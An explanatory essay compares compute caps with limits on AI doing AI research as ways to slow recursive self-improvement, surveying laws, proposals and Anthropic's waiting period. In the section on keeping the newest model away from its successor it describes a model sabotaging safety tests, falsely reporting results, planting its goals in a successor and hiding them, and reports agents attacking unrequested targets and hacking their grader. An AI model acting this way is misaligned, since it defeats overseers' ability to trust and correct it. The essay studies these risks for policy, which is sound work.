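# Capping compute or limiting AI research ability as a brake on recursive self-improvement

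## How AI research feeds back into AI capability, and where it could be slowed

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do more of the building. The early computer scientist I. J. Good described its extreme form in 1964, predicting that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". This remained a thought experiment for decades because people did all the research, but the leading AI companies now use their own best models to help build the next ones.

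In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that AI has not reached this stage. But the feedback loop between AI research and AI capability can also speed up while humans are still involved, so the question of slowing it arises well before full autonomy.

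*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) is based on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. It gives two reasons to slow this feedback. First, as AI systems do more of the research, people follow and check less of it, and may miss faults in a new model, including goals its developers never intended. Second, faster progress leaves companies, governments and the public less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them.

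### The loop, step by step

AI research combines scientific work (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting odd results and deciding which projects get computing power) with engineering (writing code, monitoring runs, fixing bugs and assembling datasets). An AI system's *research ability* is how well it can do all of this, and *compute* is the computing work that chips do in the process. Both enter the feedback loop at several points.

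1. An AI system proposes and runs experiments. The laboratory runs many copies of its current model as agents, programs that write code, launch jobs and read the results. Running the agents takes compute. Anthropic had about 30,000 of them at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). The experiments take compute as well, since a typical one trains a small model with and without some change and compares the two. Research ability determines which changes the agents try and how much each experiment reveals.

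2. Some experiments yield better algorithms or better data. The laboratory spends compute on retesting promising results at larger scale, and on having models generate and filter training data. One company employee at the CSET workshop described using AI tools to make around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that score a model's attempts. Research ability at this step is mostly judgement about which results to trust.

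3. The laboratory trains a new model with the improvements. This takes a long run on a large number of chips. Research ability helps to keep the run healthy. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two to three days.

4. The new model does better research. It takes over as the agent in step 1, often before the public can use it. It also needs compute to run, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between the agents and the experiments that the agents want to launch.

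AI research needs both researchers and compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running.

The best evidence on AI research ability concerns carrying out experiments. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended test, Anthropic asked Claude agents to work on a problem from AI safety research, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance in about a week.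 The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic asked Claude to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the test is better for measuring improvement between models than for comparing models with people.

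### What compute is and where it goes

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training a large model takes so many that people write the totals as powers of ten. Some laws, for example, attach duties to training that uses more than 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros). "Compute" can also mean the stock of chips able to do this work, which analysts often count in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

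Laboratories use compute in three ways:

- Training compute is all the FLOP that go into producing one model. It covers pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and the reinforcement learning that follows, in which it practises tasks and learns from its scores.
- Inference compute goes into running a finished model, for customers or for the laboratory's own work.
- Research compute goes into experiments, data generation and AI research agents, as well as into training new models inside the laboratory.

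Training, inference and research compute overlap. When Anthropic has Claude work on an experiment, the chips are running inference for research. Training a new model also counts as research compute. Anyone drafting a limit has to decide how to classify such cases.

A limit on the size of a single training run would leave most of a laboratory's research compute untouched. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025. It also found that the final training runs that produce released models made up a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax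 and Z.ai. Measured in FLOP, the share could be somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of training compute, measured against an earlier method. Multiplying it by the physical compute gives effective compute:

E = A × C

Here C is physical training compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year in which A = 1. E is what *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls "effective training compute", the compute that the base-year method would have needed to reach the same capability.

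Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in the base year, so E is also 10^26. Its researchers then find methods three times as efficient, while its chips and the length of its training runs stay the same. C stays at 10^26, A rises to 3, and E becomes 3 × 10^26. The new model is as good as one trained with three times the compute under the old method. The laboratory could instead use the new methods to rebuild the old model with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress in both directions, by looking for later models that match an earlier one with less compute and for ones that beat it with about the same amount.

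A tripling is realistic for the example, because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimated gain of roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a training job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

Over longer periods C has sometimes grown far more than A. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, pretraining efficiency improved 5 to 50 times and effective compute grew 100,000 to a million times. Dividing the growth in effective compute by the efficiency gain implies that physical compute grew about 20,000-fold. These figures leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would raise the growth in effective compute to closer to ten million times.

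A and C are less independent than the identity suggests, because some algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the innovations it tested gave small gains that were the same at every scale, and that together these came to less than tenfold, a minor share of the total progress. If much of the rest depends on large runs, holding C down also holds back some of the growth in A. The term "effective compute" is also used in different ways. Toner and colleagues use it for the amount of compute needed to reach a fixed training loss (a measure of a model's prediction errors), which is closer to A than to E.

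The loop can continue while C stays constant. Research ability raises A if there is enough research compute to test ideas. A higher A raises E, which produces a model with more research ability than the last.

### How far the loop has closed

The most direct public figure comes from Anthropic. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published in September 2026, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. (Reuters gives the starting point as 1% in March.)

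Anthropic took its definition of "led" from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks. Epoch AI similarly divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2 the AI assists while a human leads. At level 3 it collaborates, doing large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4 it leads, completing most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Level 5 is full autonomy. Anthropic used its own models to rate the company's work on this scale. By these ratings, Claude led 26% of the work, AI collaborated on more than 90%, and none was fully autonomous.

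The number is best treated as a rough estimate, because Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and using a company's models to grade how much those models do is not a neutral measurement. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor these measurements, which would help with the grading but would not make the scale less vague. Still, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in about six months is too large for loose grading alone to explain, unless the grading changed.

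The 26% is a share of work, so it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but a share of code doesn't measure research progress either. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, Luke James quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who objected that Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. James adds that the company didn't break down how much recent progress came from the feedback loop and how much from more compute, more data and human-led research. The evaluation organisation METR has since tried to estimate the speed-up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

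### Where the loop might lead

The CSET workshop took place a year before these figures, and its participants disagreed about what rising automation would do. Toner and colleagues describe several scenarios. In the "explosion" scenario, AI first makes research perhaps 20% more productive, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive, and progress soon overcomes whatever had been hard to automate. The "fizzle" scenario begins the same way, but the extra research yields too little to keep the gains compounding, and capabilities level off early. In the "expanding pie" scenario, research may go very fast, but people keep finding that it needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

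A further picture rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about processes in which only some parts get faster. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go only ten times as fast, because the other 10% would take as long as before. With Anthropic's figure of 26%, research would go at most about 1.35 times as fast, though Claude's real effect could well be larger, since it also helps with much of the other 74%. On this view, the work that is hard to automate limits the pace of research, and humans stay closely involved.

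The participants with strong opinions expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or a slower rise and an earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement in advance, because each group can explain away the other's evidence. For example, models in 2025 had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. One group saw this as a lack of general intelligence, while the other saw a gap in the software tools that would soon be filled. Participants broadly agreed, however, that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for now.

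Compute is on the workshop's list of possible bottlenecks, and it matters most for choosing a brake. If a shortage of chips limits experiments, better AI researchers add little, and restricting the chip supply slows the whole loop. If AI researchers can get around the shortage with cleverer or smaller experiments, AI keeps improving under the cap. A compute cap also looks easier to enforce than a limit on research ability. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and nobody has a comparable way to count ideas.

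One side would cap compute (C), because inspectors can count chips and every round of the feedback loop uses them. The other would limit what raises algorithmic efficiency (A), because each rise in A gets more capability out of the same C. It would restrict how capable an AI system working on its successors may be, or require a waiting period before the system starts that work.

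## The case for capping compute

People who want to cap compute can accept that AI is becoming a good researcher. Their claim is that any researcher, human or artificial, can do only so much with a fixed number of chips. The argument runs as follows:

1. A research idea changes no capability until someone trains or runs a model with it.
2. Finding out which ideas work takes experiments, which also need compute.
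3. Compute is physical and countable and comes from a few suppliers, while research ability is diffuse and useful for everything.
4. So a cap on compute bounds the feedback loop, however good the researchers become.

Premise 1 is almost trivially true, because a better training method doesn't improve any model until a laboratory uses compute to apply it. But a new way to fine-tune a finished model, or a better program for guiding it through long tasks, may take a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training, so a compute cap does little to restrict such improvements.

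The argument depends more on premise 2, which ties the search for ideas to the supply of chips. If an AI agent comes up with a hundred ideas in an afternoon, it still needs chips to test each one.

AI agents that do research need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), remarked in 2026 that automated AI research looks like "compute in a trench coat", which suggests that AI research labour is compute in another form. If so, a compute cap would restrict research more once AI takes it over, because research labour and experiments would then draw on the same capped supply of chips. A cap does not limit the labour of human researchers.

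The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, defends premise 3 in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he argues that software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, while advanced chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. A single firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, TSMC manufactures the vast majority, and a handful of companies such as Nvidia design them. A government could therefore check compliance with a limit with the cooperation of a few large companies, partly through security features in the chips themselves. Research ability has no such choke point, because a model that can write and debug an experiment can also write and debug a payroll system. A rule against the skill would therefore also affect ordinary customers.

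The scarcity will not last forever. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given level of computing performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, a cluster that costs $5 million today would cost about $840,000 in five years. Many more organizations could then afford one, and inspectors would have many more owners to watch.

### How far a cap bounds the loop

The premises support only a weaker conclusion, as a hypothetical example shows. A laboratory has 100,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and gets 40% of that in practice. Over a year it can do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for roughly 12,600 experiments of 10^23 FLOP each. If one experiment in a hundred finds an improvement, and each improvement raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%, the laboratory makes about 126 improvements in the year, and efficiency grows by a factor of 1.01^126, or about 3.5.

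If the same laboratory had better researchers, who chose their experiments so well that one in fifty succeeded, it would make 252 improvements and efficiency would grow about 12-fold. Progress would be much faster even though the cap held and nobody ran an extra experiment. To restore the old pace, a regulator would have to take away half the chips.

A cap limits the number of experiments of a given size, while research ability determines how much researchers learn from each one and how small it can be. A cap would hold back progress however good the researchers become only if there were a fairly low ceiling on what anyone can learn from a FLOP. A more defensible claim is that, at any given level of research ability, a laboratory with fewer chips learns less. A cap would then still be a useful brake, especially while the supply of chips is growing quickly, but how useful depends on how easily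 research labour can replace compute.

### What each kind of limit reaches

People use "compute limit" for rules that do very different things to the loop.

- A compute threshold attaches legal duties to training above a set amount. It acts on neither premise 1 nor premise 2, because a developer that carries out the duties may train as large a model as it likes.
- A per-run cap forbids any single training run above a set amount. It acts on premise 1, and only on the training half of it. Experiments and inference stay free. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run, the laboratory above could still train a dozen models at the limit each year, or run all 12,600 of its experiments.
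- A cap on cluster size or speed limits how many chips may work together, or how many FLOP per second they may do. It acts on premise 1 by stretching out large training runs and by slowing very large systems once they are running. It acts on premise 2 only where an experiment is itself large, since a thousand small experiments can run on a thousand separate clusters.
- A cap on the total stock of chips, whether for a company, a country or the world, acts on both premises, and on the AI agents as well. A laboratory with half the chips has half as much compute to divide between training, experiments and agents.

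Only the cap on the total stock of compute matches the four-step argument, and even that cap would not necessarily reduce a company's research. A company that splits its compute about evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, could lose half its chips and continue all its research if it stopped serving customers, although it would then need another source of funding for it.

The per-run cap is the easiest to write into law because legislators already have a unit and a counting method for it, but it does not restrict most of the self-improvement loop.

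### The thresholds now in law

Every compute limit in the main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York is a threshold rather than a cap. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by the governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, gives the clearest reasoning for this approach. It defends training compute as a first filter that helps regulators identify early the few models that deserve a closer look. Training compute correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. No other measure available at the time had all three properties. But Heim and Koessler also called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They wanted the threshold to trigger scrutiny such as evaluations, whose results would decide what the developer must do. The properties that make compute useful for selecting models to examine don't show that capping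 it would be a good brake on recursive self-improvement.

The EU has the lowest threshold. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk text, current to July 2026), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Providers of these models have extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one.

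*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA archive, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York copied California's definition of covered models. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

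None of these three laws is a brake on recursive self-improvement, because none limits compute or experiments. A company may train a model with 10^28 FLOP in California if it publishes the required documents. New York goes slightly further: a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs.

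California and New York share the provision that applies most directly to the feedback loop. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. Running AI research agents is an internal use, so a state official could in principle first learn of a dangerous speed-up from these summaries, but would have no power under these provisions to slow it.

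The thresholds are also becoming less useful as filters. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. By that count, these models fall below the California and New York threshold, and releasing one would not by itself require a transparency report. The EU's threshold, ten times lower, covers tens of models. It is hard to see what single number between the two would now separate the models that matter from the rest.

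### Aguirre's caps

Aguirre proposes prohibiting AI systems from exceeding two compute limits. The first is 10^27 FLOP for the total compute that goes into any AI output. The second is 10^20 FLOP per second for a running system, which Aguirre equates to about 100,000 H100s. A system running at that speed would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days. Both limits could be changed, and no existing model had used 10^27 FLOP when Aguirre chose that number.

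The proposal includes a rate limit because a system's power also depends on how fast it runs, not just on its training. Someone who could not train a larger model might run a permitted one at very high speed. However, the limit applies to each system, and the proposal does not restrict how many separate systems a company runs, so an organisation with tens of thousands of independent research agents could stay within it.

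The rules for counting compute are more relevant to recursive self-improvement than the numerical limits. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define a model's training compute as all the computation that could have affected it, going back to the last point where a person made a significant change. If an older model generated training data for a new one, the older model's training counts too. Trial models that a human looked at and discarded do not count.

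Suppose a laboratory trains a new model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, using data from an older model that took 5 × 10^26 to train. Generating the data took another 10^26, so the total is 8 × 10^26, which is under the cap. Before the main run, the laboratory also trained ten trial models at 3 × 10^25 each to find the best settings. If a researcher chose among them, the discarded trials add nothing to the total. If the older model chose, the definition implies that all ten count, because their results shaped the new model without a human decision in between. The total then rises to 1.1 × 10^27, which makes the new model illegal.

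Aguirre's cap would therefore tighten as people became less involved, and it would cover experiments that an ordinary per-run cap ignores. But a company could weaken this advantage by having an employee approve each choice the AI makes, which would keep its total down. An inspector would then have to judge whether the approval was a genuine decision. The calculation also requires a full history of how the model was developed, which is much harder to establish than the number of chips in a building, so the cap loses some of the simplicity that made compute attractive in premise 3.

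Aguirre would introduce the caps in stages. The US government would first ask companies to halt any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep computing. The United States and China would then negotiate an agreement to set up an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms.

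The caps are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre calls them "a somewhat blunt tool" for anything short of that and relies on liability and safety regulation for the rest. He adds in a footnote that it would be wise to forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously, which would limit what AI may do rather than how much FLOP it uses. Events since 2025 support his caution. By the usual way of counting, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of the permitted total, so the cap would not have stopped them while Claude's share of Anthropic's research was rising to a quarter. The cap might start to constrain new models soon. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's next larger model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

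### Plan A and the monitored clusters

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group recommends this scenario, in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The plan relies on chips being countable. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the plan's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them into inspected data centres. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a similar figure, about 99% of AI compute, and argues that a covert project could not keep pace with the monitored ones.

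The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement by the same group, restricts how chips are used without setting a fixed cap on their number. It divides data centres into two types. Inference data centres may only run approved models for customers. Research data centres may train models and run experiments, monitored by American and Chinese auditors. AI systems that do AI research must run inside the research data centres, where the rules treat them as the highest-risk use. This keeps training, experiments and research agents in a few places that both governments can monitor.

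The plan would also make almost all AI research public as it happens, including the algorithms. Only model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), some training data and a few other sensitive details would stay secret. To protect the weights, the plan would limit the data leaving a research data centre to a total of about one megabyte per second. At that rate, sending a written description of a new algorithm would take about a second, while sending a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days, even if nothing else were being sent.

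According to backslashN, Plan A treats publishing algorithms as safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* does not go that far, and its planners expect that algorithms "will probably leak to covert projects". They estimate the leaked share at roughly 67% under full publication, compared with 47% if auditors filtered what was published and 14% if the researchers could not leave the site. They accept the greater leakage because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects, and because they think outside experts can catch mistakes in a safety argument only if they can see the research. Their main protection against leaks is to keep companies from developing new algorithms. The two governments would limit the rate of algorithmic progress directly, and publication would help by removing the commercial reward for a secret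 breakthrough.

Plan A is a poor example of a pure compute cap. In the scenario, most of the improvement comes from larger training runs while governments hold algorithms back. A pure cap would do nearly the opposite, letting researchers work freely on a fixed stock of chips. Under Plan A, governments control compute in order to enforce a limit on algorithms. One of the planners concedes in *Additional research for Plan A* that a version mainly limiting compute would be "more enforceable than our version". The transparency plan also considers an outright ban on compute-intensive AI research, a simpler option similar to a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Inspectors could enforce the ban using only declarations of compute and physical visits, without looking at anyone's code.

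Plan A still depends heavily on monitoring, because a leaked algorithm is dangerous only to the extent that someone outside the system can use it. Anthropic's disclosure makes the monitoring harder. A reader's objection in *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100 equivalents for a secret project. If those chips could work together at 40% of their peak speed, they would do 10^26 FLOP in about two days. A covert project with the right algorithms and data could then reproduce many of the leading models of 2026 almost as soon as it was running.

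Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the more worrying capabilities need, and that Anthropic's statement does not rule out that its strongest models used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0, with newer methods reducing the compute needed for an equivalent model to about 10^26. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the same hypothetical cluster would finish the larger run in under a week. The compute needed for experiments would hold back a covert project that had to make its own discoveries, but Plan A would publish most of the discoveries that the monitored laboratories make.

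## The case for limiting how far AI may do AI research

A leaked algorithm weakens Plan A because it raises the algorithmic efficiency (A) of whoever receives it, and chip inspections cannot reverse that gain. People who would limit AI's research ability see the same problem in laboratories that obey every rule. A compute cap limits only physical compute (C), while automated research keeps raising A, and each gain helps build a better AI researcher.

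Suppose a government freezes C for three years while efficiency grows threefold a year, the estimate used earlier. Effective compute grows 27-fold. If AI doubles the speed of research, the laboratory makes six years of improvements in that time, and effective compute grows 3^6, or 729-fold. Halving the chips at the start would halve either total and reduce the number of experiments the laboratory could run, but it would be a one-time cut while efficiency kept multiplying every year. A limit on AI's research ability would slow that yearly growth.

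AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a 2025 supplement to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, expects the most dramatic progress to come from AI doing AI research. It forecasts vast improvement within months or years, mainly because developers use compute more efficiently, not because they have more of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this process has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank IFP, is more cautious. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but says that how much acceleration will follow is less well understood.

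The argument depends on AI continuing to improve while compute stays fixed, and researchers disagree about whether it would. AI researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, by the research organisation Forethought, expected experiments to remain a bottleneck. But they also thought AI labour could learn significantly more from limited compute by designing better experiments, running them at smaller scale or choosing improvements that need no large experiment. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes instead that the input to algorithmic progress is experimental compute. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and rules out a software-only takeoff. If the assumption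 is right, limiting AI's role in AI research would do little.

Whichever model is right, a research-ability limit has a practical advantage over a cap on the total stock of chips, which takes computing power from hospitals, drug designers and ordinary customers as well as from research agents. Under a research-ability limit, a laboratory could use its newest model for medicine the day it finished training, and could serve as many customers as its chips allow.

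A limit on research ability needs a definition of AI research. It could borrow the one Dean and Larsen (2026) give in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which covers any work that makes AI more capable, from filtering data to running research agents. They acknowledge many edge cases. Safety research is an obvious one, since a better method for scoring a model's honesty may also improve the scoring of its code.

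### Keeping the newest model away from its successor

An AI system that does AI research handles the data, practice tasks and code that shape the next model. A model with goals of its own could do some of this work badly on purpose, for example by falsely reporting that a safety test found nothing. It could also slip in data or scoring rules that pass its goals on to its successor. A compute cap offers little protection, because neither kind of tampering needs many chips.

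Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that limiting which models may do AI research would both slow takeoff and postpone the point at which the AI systems doing that research are capable of sabotage or of aligning the next model to themselves. Amodei's September essay describes a related incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Hacking a grader is much less serious than a model aligning its successor to itself, but AI research gives models regular access to graders.

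Limiting AI's role in AI research delays the point at which a new model can help train the next one, and this protection is only as good as the testing done during the delay. Developers could study the new model for months, but a model that could hide its goals for that long would still be allowed to help train the next one.

### The nine-month lag

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project responded in August with four options for domestic regulation, which they had spent about a week on and called tentative. Their third option limits the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research, and the limit could rise over time. Their best guess at a workable version is to allow only models that finished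 training at least "perhaps 9 months" earlier.

Two members of the group later distinguished a *lag* from a *freeze* in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). A lag limits AI research to models of at least a certain age, or to models no more capable than those the company had that long ago. A freeze bars every model above a fixed capability level from AI research. The choice between age and capability matters because, under a lag based on capability, a laboratory could use its latest methods to build a small model that matches the nine-month-old one, then run many more copies of it on the same chips.

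Suppose a laboratory's models gain one point a month on a capability scale, and the newest stands at 100 when a nine-month lag begins. The best model permitted to do research is the one from nine months before, at 91. If progress stays steady, a year later the newest model is at 112 and the best permitted one is at 103. The permitted model is still nine points behind, but it is better than any model was when the rule began. A lag cannot stop the loop, because every model eventually becomes old enough to do research.

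It can slow the loop, because the speed of progress depends on the researcher. Take an extreme case in which AI does all the research, compute is no obstacle, and the speed of progress is proportional to the ability of the model doing the work. Without a rule, ability grows exponentially at a yearly rate r. With a lag of τ years, it settles into exponential growth at a lower rate g, where

g = r × e^(−gτ)

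The last factor, e^(−gτ), is the permitted model's ability as a fraction of the newest model's. Solving the equation for different rules gives these doubling times:

| Rule | If ability would otherwise double every 12 months | If it would otherwise double every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 12.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 60-day wait | 13.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 90-day wait | 13.9 months | 4.7 months |
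| Nine-month lag | 17.2 months | 7.2 months |

The nine-month lag lengthens the slow loop's doubling time by less than half but more than doubles the fast loop's. Models improve more in nine months when progress is fast, so the lag slows research most when a regulator would most want it slowed. Growth is still exponential in every row. Under a freeze, the permitted researcher would never improve, so in this simple model progress would continue at a constant speed rather than compound.

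### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" as one of five principles for legislation. The essay describes AI's role in AI research as a spectrum, from uses that have been routine for years, such as writing code to filter data, to full autonomy. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to reach full autonomy, and wants a principled line somewhere in between.

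The proposed limit is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. In the essay, Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) notes that the company may still use the model for safety and security work, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports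 that the company may lengthen the wait, and describes the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI laboratories.

How much a wait before using new models in research matters depends on how often they arrive. If a laboratory finishes a significantly better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of research for about a sixth of the time. A 90-day wait keeps the laboratory one model behind permanently. If self-improvement sped up until a new model arrived every month, a 90-day wait would keep the laboratory three models behind.

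Two estimates of the delay roughly agree, but both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This projection generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. With a 14-day wait, the delays shrink to about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

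In both estimates, the final delay can be longer than the wait, because slower research at one stage also postpones the next. The delay is still short because the laboratory keeps using its best permitted model, which is only slightly behind. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment. By these estimates, even the 90-day version would provide less than half a year.

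The mathematician Olle Häggström calculates the delay without a takeoff model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, even if no research happens during them. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. Lifland calls waiting periods promising and thinks the 14-day version is useful practice, but he wants a longer period.

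If the wait starts only when training ends, a laboratory could use a partly trained model for research before declaring the training finished. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, therefore proposes applying the rule to checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90. The post would let training continue during the wait, partly because a ban would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

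### The threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy

A lag and a waiting period both restrict which model does the research. A company could instead track the pace of research and act when AI makes it too fast. Anthropic has a threshold of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle catastrophic risks. Anthropic describes the threshold as AI doubling the rate of progress. It clarified this definition in April 2026 after readers found the wording unclear. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

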